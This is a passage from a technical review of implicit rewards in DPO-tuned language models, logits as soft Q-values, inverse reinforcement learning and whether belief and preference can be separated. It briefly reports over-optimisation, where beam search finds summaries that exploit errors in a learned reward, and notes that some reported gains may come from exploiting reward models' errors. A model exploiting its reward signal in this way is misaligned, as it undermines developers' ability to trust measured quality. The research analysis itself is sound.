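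The first row also shows why the implicit reward is the log-ratio instead of the raw log-probability. The tuned model still answers B 72% of the time, so the raw log-probability ranks B first even though A has the higher reward. The raw log-probability is the sum of the log-ratio and the reference model's log-probability, and the latter depends on things such as how common a phrasing is.

Computing an implicit reward requires the reference model, as well as $\beta$ to put the reward on the right scale. With a different reference model, the same tuned model would have a different implicit reward. Raheja and Pochhi note that the log-ratio is undefined where the reference model gives an answer zero probability and poorly calibrated where that probability is small. An error that doubles a probability from one in a billion to two in a billion changes the log-ratio as much as a change from 0.4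 to 0.8.

The existence of an implicit reward is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that supervised fine-tuning also learns a reward of this form, but almost any change to a model defines one. If $r$ is set to $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, then $Z=1$ and the formula returns $\pi$, so every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio. This holds even for a model made by adding random noise to the reference model's parameters. Whether the implicit reward matches what people prefer should therefore be tested on new answers.

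### How well the implicit reward ranks answers

The natural comparison for the implicit reward is an explicit reward model, the kind that RLHF uses. It adds a layer to the same network that turns the hidden representation of the whole answer into one number. Researchers can train both on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They then measure accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, which is 50% for random guessing.

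*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five such settings, and 7% lower in the worst. Lin and colleagues also used each reward model to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the model trained with explicit rewards beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time on a standard test, compared with 11.1% for the model trained with implicit rewards.

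In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to write right ones. This refutes the explanation that its job is harder because raising an answer's reward also means becoming more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. The log-ratio measures relative change, so a model can separate right from wrong answers by a gap of 1 at $\beta=0.5$ while multiplying the probability of right answers by at most 7.4. If that probability was one in a trillion, the model still almost never writes one. In an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0%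 for the explicit model, but never generated a valid route.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of model learns. Suppose a training pair prefers the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, a training step changes only the two rows of the output matrix that produce the logits for "Yes" and "No". The logits for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so their log-probabilities move by the same amount and the model learns nothing about which is better. An explicit model scores the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for "Yes" and "Sure", so what it learns about "Yes" carries over to "Sure". With longer answers, raising the probability of the preferred wording can even lower that of its synonyms, because the probabilities of all the words that could come next sum to one.

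To test this, they trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance. Compared with the reference model, an implicit model trained to agree had shifted towards disagreement when the wording was new.

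In more realistic tests, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
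| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. The gap on new chat pairs is also larger than Lin and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues attribute it to test answers that resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. Removing the reference model from the score didn't close the gap.

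In these failures, the log-ratio doesn't match human preferences, but it still describes the tuned model accurately, since the model did become less likely to write the paraphrases it should have favoured. The model behaves as if its reward depended partly on wording. So if one of two answers has a higher log-ratio, that shows that tuning favoured that string of words, but it is weaker evidence that tuning favoured the answer's meaning.

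### Log-ratios as rewards for single steps

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is the log-ratio, so each step of a mathematical solution can be scored separately by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. Models that score steps are called process reward models, and they usually need expensive step-by-step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a model only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and used the log-ratio of each step as its reward.

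They tested the scores with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several solutions and a scorer picks one. The solutions picked by the DPO-trained scorer were correct 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations from it. A variant trained with a simple right-or-wrong loss reached 48.4% and needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd. Leaving out the reference model when scoring made little difference here, perhaps because the candidates were all solutions to the same problem in a similar style.

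The models that scored solutions well had become worse at solving problems. The original model solved 45.2% of test problems by itself, but after DPO it solved 25.8%. The closed-form optimal policy for a reward on correctness is at least as accurate as the reference model, so the DPO model was far from that policy even though its log-ratios ranked solutions well. The loss only compares solutions in the training set, and probability can move from both solutions in a pair to other text.

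Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the same scores for reinforcement learning in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME). According to Wang and colleagues' survey, PRIME keeps an implicit reward model separate from the policy. As the policy changes, PRIME retrains the reward model on whether the policy's new answers are correct, then combines its token-level rewards with the reward for the final answer. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME, starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, achieved an average gain of 15.1% over supervised fine-tuning on reasoning benchmarks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, where each step is an action, and shows that its loss is a Bradley–Terry comparison between two sums of step rewards.

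Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that using only summed log-ratios in the loss is a weakness. A total of 1 could come from two steps worth 0.5 each, or from one worth 3 and another worth −2, and the training labels don't distinguish between these cases. They tested whether the scores could locate errors in solutions written in an unfamiliar format. A DPO-trained model scored 27.8 out of 100, and one trained with Yuan and colleagues' right-or-wrong loss scored 25.4. Gao and colleagues then trained the average log-ratio of every partial solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct, which raised the score to 39.1. Their model still computes its scores from log-ratios, so the problem was not the form of the reward but the training, since a log-ratio is informative about a single step only if training has tied it to something at that step.

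### How comparisons can distort accurate probabilities

Pairwise training can also damage probabilities that were correct beforehand. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that predicts which of 12 outcomes will occur when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. The true frequencies are known because the simulator runs each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. After the model was trained on these frequencies, its probability of an accident was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average for new layouts.

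The model was then trained on comparisons from a truthful judge. For each comparison, the simulator drew an actual outcome, and the judge preferred whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. Shi and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the model's probabilities, which is equivalent to DPO with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that treats all outcomes alike. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred for that push.

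For example, suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the centre. "Left" and "right" each beat the other half the time. When the cube lands on the right, "centre" beats "left" because it is closer to where the cube landed, and when the cube lands on the left, "centre" beats "right" for the same reason. All three descriptions therefore win half the time against each rival, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives each a probability of one third. An outcome that never happens can score as high as the others because the score measures how often it wins comparisons.

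More data didn't help, because the distorted distribution is the optimum of the loss. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that this optimum puts 37.9 points on outcomes that don't occur, close to what they then observed. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounts for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points there. The distorted model still usually ranked the right outcome as most likely, but with the old safety threshold, wrongful rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13% of all the pushes tested. Choosing a new threshold removed most of this increase, but that requires knowing the true frequencies. When the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, the shift was still about 29 points, but it harmed decisions only slightly.

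The experiment covers one simulated task and one small model, and Shi and colleagues didn't train with an ordinary reference model. With one, the formula suggests that the distortion would take another form. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the reference model already gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the side that came up always wins the comparison. Heads wins 60% of comparisons, so DPO trains the implicit reward gap towards $\log 1.5$. The tuned odds on heads are then $1.5\times1.5^{1/\beta}$, which gives heads a probability of 0.69 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$. The tuned probability includes the coin's bias twice, once from the reference model and once from the comparisons, but the correct 60% can still be recovered from the implicit reward gap.

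## Token logits as soft Q-values

An answer's implicit reward splits into one term per token, but a single term is hard to interpret when the reward arrives only after the last token. Reinforcement learning handles delayed rewards with Q-values, which measure the reward that follows from an action. With a KL penalty, the best policy is a softmax over these Q-values, just as a language model's output is a softmax over its logits.

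### Writing as a series of decisions

In the token-level decision process, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The next state $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended. Each token can receive a reward $r(s,a)$, though in most fine-tuning only the last one does. The process stops when the model writes the end-of-sequence token.

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest score that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting both the rewards and the KL penalty. It is zero once the text has ended. The soft Q-value of a token adds up what the token earns now, how likely the reference model was to write it, and the value of the state it leads to:

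$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s')$$

A policy that behaves optimally after this token then has an expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=V^*(s)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\Big\|\,\exp\frac{Q^*-V^*}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$ is the number that makes the distribution on the right sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is

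$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

These are the soft Bellman equations, which are solved backwards from the ends of all possible texts to the prompt. If a model follows this policy when sampling at temperature 1, each of its logits equals $Q^*/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all tokens at that position.

Because $Q^*$ includes $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a tuned logit mixes the reference model's prior probability with future reward. Subtracting the reference model's part leaves

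$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

This quantity is the advantage, which measures how much the token improves on the value of the state in which the model chose it. Some researchers leave the reference term out of $Q$ and multiply by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ when sampling, so "Q-value" can mean $Q$ with or without that term.

### A two-step example

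Suppose the first token can be X or Y. X ends the answer with a reward of 1. Y leads to a second choice between a good ending worth 1 and a bad ending worth 0. The reference model gives every option a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=0.5$.

The calculation starts after Y, where the good ending has a Q-value of $1+0.5\log 0.5=0.65$ and the bad one has $-0.35$. The soft value after Y is therefore $0.5\log(e^{1.31}+e^{-0.69})=0.72$. One step earlier, X has a Q-value of 0.65, and Y has $0.5\log 0.5+0.72=0.37$. The softmax of these two numbers, each divided by 0.5, gives X a probability of 0.64 and Y 0.36.

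A policy that writes Y can still earn the full reward by choosing the good ending, so an ordinary Q-value under the best policy would be 1 for both tokens. The soft value of 0.72 is lower because the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model's even split. It is higher than 0.5, the average reward if the reference model wrote the ending.

If the reference model instead gives X a probability of only 0.1, the tuned model writes X 16% of the time. Y now has the higher logit, even though X leads to more reward. X still has the higher advantage, at 0.25 against −0.04 for Y. The gap is 0.28, the same as when the reference model gave X and Y equal probability.

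*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives these values a more concrete meaning when rewards only mark success or failure. Leaving out the reference term, the value of a partial answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability that the reference model would go on to succeed from there. A failure still counts as a success with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is negligible when $\beta$ is small. The optimal policy then multiplies each token's reference probability by the factor by which the token changes the chance of success. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, but 40% of the time after writing a certain first step, the optimal policy doubles the probability of that step. An optimal log-ratio therefore contains a forecast of the reference model's success, not of whether any statement in the text is true.

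### From rewards to Q-values and back

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on DPO, make the best-known case for this reading in *From r to Q*. Using logits as Q-values is an older idea, which *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) credits to a 2022 paper in which Han Guo and others trained text generators this way. Rafailov and colleagues added a proof that, given a reference model and $\beta$, rewards and optimal Q-values correspond one to one in the token-level process.

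For one direction of the proof, any Q-values are optimal for the reward $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)-V(s')$. For the other direction, suppose two different rewards had the same Q-values. Work backwards from the ends of the texts to the first token where the rewards differ. The rewards agree on all later tokens, so the Q-values at this token must differ, a contradiction. The argument relies on a text only getting longer and never returning to an earlier state.

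Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. But the logits contain a free constant at every position, which the softmax cancels. In the two-step example, adding 10 to both Q-values after Y changes the implied reward for writing Y from 0 to −10 and adds 10 to the reward for either ending. The policy and the total reward of every answer stay the same. So the probabilities alone don't determine how much reward each token earned. The log-ratio avoids this ambiguity by adopting the convention that each step's reward is its advantage.

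When token rewards are summed over an answer, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total log-ratio plus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when their sums are compared. DPO's loss, originally derived for whole answers, is therefore also the correct loss for comparing sums of token rewards.

### What happened in a summarisation model

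Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this structure in the language model Pythia 2.8B after training it with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer with a $38,000 salary, they changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, then computed each token's log-ratio. The false tokens got lower scores, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. A low log-ratio is more informative here than a low probability because it discounts tokens that were already unlikely under the reference model. However, this illustration used only a few hand-altered summaries, and Gao and colleagues' more systematic test found a DPO-trained model much less reliable at locating errors.

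The theory also predicts that searching for the continuation with the most reward, counting the reference term and the value of the state it reaches, is equivalent to searching for the continuation to which the optimal policy assigns the highest probability. Beam search looks for this most probable continuation by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. When GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the human-preferred ones, the model's won 10–15% more often with five beams than with one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a search finds text that scores well because of errors in the learned reward. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence that the probabilities encode value, because beam search also changes the output of models that nobody has tuned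 for reward.

They also explain why DPO often makes the preferred answers in its training data less likely. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at zero and has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the implicit rewards of 0.21 and −0.79 average −0.19 under the reference probabilities. The preferred answer became more likely in that example. But developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which then resemble its samples, so their implicit rewards should fall on average too. In the experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both fell when supervised fine-tuning came first, although the gap between them grew. Without that stage, the implicit rewards of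 the preferred answers stayed above zero. An answer with a negative implicit reward may therefore still be one that raters preferred.

### When the reading can be wrong

Every language model is optimal for some reward, so calling its logits Q-values tells us no more about what it has learned than saying it has an implicit reward.

Checking the model for internal consistency doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues define the value of a partial answer as the value of the prompt plus the sum of the log-ratios so far. The soft Bellman equations require each value to equal the soft average of the values one token later. With this definition, the requirement reduces to the tuned model's next-token probabilities summing to 1, so every model satisfies the equations at every token before the last, whatever its parameters.

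This reading can be tested at the end of the answer, where the sum must equal a reward that someone else assigned. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the two match for every possible answer, every earlier value is also correct and the policy is optimal. A researcher can also test a value in the middle of an answer by sampling many completions of the partial answer from the reference model and comparing their success rate with the value that the log-ratios imply.

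### Reward in models that only predict text

Two groups have extended this reading to models trained without any reward. Both use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains an "endogenous reward".

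The proof uses inverse soft Q-learning, a method that looks for the Q-values that maximise the total of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ over the tokens in a dataset. This difference is a constant times the log-probability of the token under a softmax of the Q-values, so the method has the same objective as next-token prediction. The logits of the trained model are therefore a solution. A token's endogenous reward is its Q-value minus the value of the next state, and computing it requires no reference model. The sum of these rewards over an answer equals the answer's log-probability times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

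The endogenous reward ranks answers to a prompt by the probability the model assigns them. To interpret this as a ranking by quality, Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text followed an optimal soft policy for some true reward. This assumption is consistent with any text, because any set of frequencies is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of those frequencies. If 80% of sentences about a coin mention heads and the other 20% mention tails, the endogenous reward of "heads" exceeds that of "tails" by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, whatever the coin's true bias.

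Under this assumption, they prove that the model's preferences between two answers differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature, $H$ is the length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. For 1,000 tokens with $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 5, but the error they measure can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for long answers. A second theorem bounds how far a model falls short of the human writers. This bound grows with $H^2$ before reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward and with $H$ after it. Both are upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the trained model is better. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises this reward always writes the most probable answer.

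In the experiments, the endogenous reward picked the better of two answers 70.2% of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and three other methods that need no training scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by category, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produces such a reward.

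Describing a person's preferences in the prompt also changed the ranking. Accuracy on academic examples was 76.9% when the prompt described academic preferences and 30.4% when it described entertainment preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues regard this as a reward that users can adjust. But a pure predictor would do the same, because an academic answer is more likely to follow a description of academic taste.

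Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In an example from Li, Xu and colleagues, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the tuned one wrote a short, clear solution. Favouring probable text could produce this improvement without measuring quality, since every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. The researchers warn that the method could amplify biases and falsehoods the model learned from its training data.

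Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, but they use a different reward in practice. They save a copy of the model halfway through supervised fine-tuning and reward each token by its log-ratio between the finished model and that copy. They then train the finished model further on this reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, in which GPT-4o preferred the result to the model before this extra training:

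| Starting model | Log-ratio to the halfway copy | Value terms from the logits kept in | Raw log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

The raw log-probability, which is the endogenous reward without its value terms, gave no clear improvement and often made results worse. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to its bias toward short answers. The log-ratio cancels most of that bias and keeps what the second half of fine-tuning added. Mathematics may have been a more favourable setting for Li, Xu and colleagues because a model's most probable solution is often correct.

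These results mean that we can't distinguish predictors from policies by the form of their logits, since both satisfy the same equations. They differ in how the logits were trained. Pretraining fits them to the frequencies of text, so the "reward" in a base model is a renamed log-frequency. Reward-based tuning adjusts them using a score from outside the text, which can rank texts differently than frequency does.

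### Training logits to be Q-values

Other researchers have used the Bellman equations to design training methods. Clavier and colleagues first considered the case where every reward is zero. The reference model is then already optimal, so training should not change it. But if training starts from the reference model's logits and treats them as Q-values, the soft Bellman equation has an error of $\beta(v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s')-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s))$ at each token, where $v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Pretraining does not push these sums to agree from one position to the next. Training would therefore correct constants that have no effect on the output, and might damage the policy in the process.

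Their method, ShiQ, rewrites the equation in terms of differences from the reference model:

$$\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s')\big)$$

Here $\ell$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the two models. With zero reward, the reference model now satisfies the equation exactly. ShiQ also sums the equation from each token to the end of the answer, because a version linking only neighbouring tokens would pass a final reward back just one token per update.

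In a small grid world with one reward along the way and another at the goal, only ShiQ reliably collected both. DPO and another method that scores whole sequences missed the first. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, Clavier and colleagues found that ShiQ matched the best alternative on single replies, using only individually scored answers instead of the pairs that the alternative needed. ShiQ did better than the alternatives on multi-turn conversations where the model called software functions and earned rewards along the way.

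*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GN-IVO, a method that avoids estimating the value of the prompt. GN-IVO samples several answers to one prompt and cuts them all off at the same randomly chosen point. It then trains the log-ratios of these partial answers so that their softmax matches the softmax of the final rewards divided by $\beta$. The prompt's value is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels. With unlimited data and capacity, the method recovers the correct values up to a constant that depends on the prompt and cut-off point.

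On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GN-IVO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 23.0% to 30.0%, and GRPO raised it to 26.6%. The two methods differ by one of the competition's 30 problems. The evidence that values for partial answers help is clearer in a chat task, where a 3-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 3.37 with GN-IVO and 2.56 with a variant that treats the whole answer as one step. The two versions were about equal in summarisation, where outputs are short. Choi and colleagues used reward models to score these tasks, so some of the gains may come from exploiting those models' errors.

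Cohen and colleagues' method, Soft Policy Optimization (SPO), estimates the prompt's value directly by sampling 800 answers from the reference model before training. It then trains the model so that the sum of an answer's log-ratios equals the reward minus that value. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Yuan and colleagues' models became good at scoring solutions but worse at writing them because their loss left out this value. A loss that requires a large log-ratio for every correct answer cannot be satisfied on problems that the reference model already usually solves.

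In tests on programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO solved more problems than SPO with a single attempt, 8.4% against 6.3%. With ten attempts at each problem, SPO did better and continued to improve during training, while PPO declined somewhat. The theory predicts this pattern for a policy that keeps many correct answers instead of settling on one.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues searched correct solutions for tokens where the reference model's chance of success changed sharply, and estimated that chance by having the model finish the solution ten times. Training the log-ratios to match these estimates significantly improved performance, while training on the same completions with only their final rewards made no difference. In theory, the final rewards determine every intermediate value, so the improvement suggests that ordinary training had left some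 of those values wrong.

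## Whether belief and preference can be factored apart

An implicit reward describes a tuned model relative to its reference model. Without the reference model, an observer has to infer both beliefs and preferences from the tuned probabilities alone. More samples don't help, because the observer can offset any change in the assumed beliefs with a change in the assumed preferences.

### Many pairs fit one policy

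Suppose a policy combines a credence $p$ with a utility $u$, which measures how much the agent wants to give each answer, in the same way as the optimal policy combines the reference model with the reward:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)\exp(u(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

Take any other distribution $p'$ that gives every answer a positive probability, and define

$$u'(y)=u(y)+\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

Any credence $p'$ with full support can be paired with a utility $u'$ such that $p'(y)\exp(u'(y)/\beta)=p(y)\exp(u(y)/\beta)$ for every answer, so $p'$ and $u'$ produce exactly the same policy $\pi$ as $p$ and $u$. Conversely, any utility $u'$ can be paired with a credence proportional to $\pi(y)\exp(-u'(y)/\beta)$. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any utility function or any credence with full support.

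In the example with two answers, the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.917. The table shows how much more the model would have to want A than B, depending on its assumed credence in A:

| Credence in A | Utility gap if $\beta=0.5$ | Utility gap if $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | −0.54 |

A credence of 0.917 would require no preference, and a higher one would require a preference for B. The two columns differ because the policy depends on utility only through $u/\beta$. An outsider usually doesn't know $\beta$, so even if they guess the credence correctly, they can't tell how strong the preference is.

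### What behaviour reveals about reward

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has produced exact results about a related problem, in which the observer knows how the environment responds to actions, assumes the agent knows this too, and tries to infer only the reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, conversely, no other additive change to the reward preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary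 transition probabilities. The free constant in a model's logits is an example of shaping.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a sharper result for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over actions. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and $v$ its value function. The proof assumes the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the strength of the bonus. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward has 40 unknown numbers, but the policy fixes only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves the values of the 10 states undetermined.

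A second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities usually determine that reward up to a constant. The environments must differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same condition from shaping theory. A model that only writes text offers little such variation, because its transitions are always the same.

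Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the result of an action. They prove that a softmax policy of known temperature determines the reward up to shaping and "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. For example, an action might lead to a good result with probability 0.6 and a bad one otherwise. A reward of 1 for the good result and 0 for the bad one averages 0.6, and so does a reward of 0.6 for each, so both produce the same policy.

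The difference matters if the probabilities change. When the chance of the good result falls to 0.1, the average reward drops to 0.1 under one reward function and stays at 0.6 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can imply any average reward. So an observer who is wrong about the probabilities the agent relies on can misjudge the agent's preferences, even with unlimited data.

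Other data can narrow the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters choose between complete sequences as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices determine each sequence's total reward up to a shared constant. Error-free comparisons give less information because they reveal only the order of the rewards.

All these results assume a particular link between reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. A person's policy therefore doesn't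 determine their reward function, and observing them in more environments doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Three degenerate explanations are barely longer than a description of the policy itself: a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero; a planner that greedily maximises a reward for doing whatever the policy does; and a planner that minimises the negative of that reward. A reasonable account of someone's goals and biases takes more code, and the same account with the reward and planner both reversed is about as simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.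 They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that they can't get from behaviour.

The developer of a language model is in a better position to separate belief from preference, because the training objective specifies how reward and probability should combine at the optimum. But a trained network may not have reached that optimum.

### Probability and utility in decision theory

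Decision theorists face the same problem when they infer a person's beliefs and desires from choices. In Leonard Savage's theory, the person chooses between acts, and each act leads to one outcome in each possible state of the world. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. As *realism and representations in decision theory* notes, Savage's theorem gives conditions under which the person's preferences maximise expected utility for a unique probability function.

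The uniqueness depends on an outcome having the same utility in every state. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and someone is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1.50 if B is true. If the value of money is proportional to its amount and the same in both states, their credence in A must be 0.6, since $0.6\times1=0.4\times1.5$. But if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them when A is true, a credence of 0.5 also fits. In general, multiplying a state's probability by some factor and dividing all utilities in that state by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Choices therefore determine only the product of probability and utility, just as the tuned policy determines only the product of $p$ and $\exp(u/\beta)$.

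Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, does not distinguish between states and outcomes. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains why with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much I want the swim depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely I would then be to drown. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, every proposition has both a probability and a utility, and its utility is the average utility of the more specific ways it could be true.

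Preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms still don't always determine the probabilities. Broome states that the utilities are unique only up to fractional linear transformations. If the utility of a proposition certain to be true is set to zero, the transformations that matter here take the form

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,(1+cU(X)),\qquad U'(X)=\frac{U(X)}{1+cU(X)}$$

for any constant $c$ that keeps $1+cU(X)$ positive for every proposition. For example, suppose fine weather and rain each have a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 1 and −1. With $c=0.2$, the probability of fine weather becomes 0.6 and its utility 0.83, while rain gets 0.4 and −1.25. The new utility rises whenever the old one does, so the person ranks every proposition as before.

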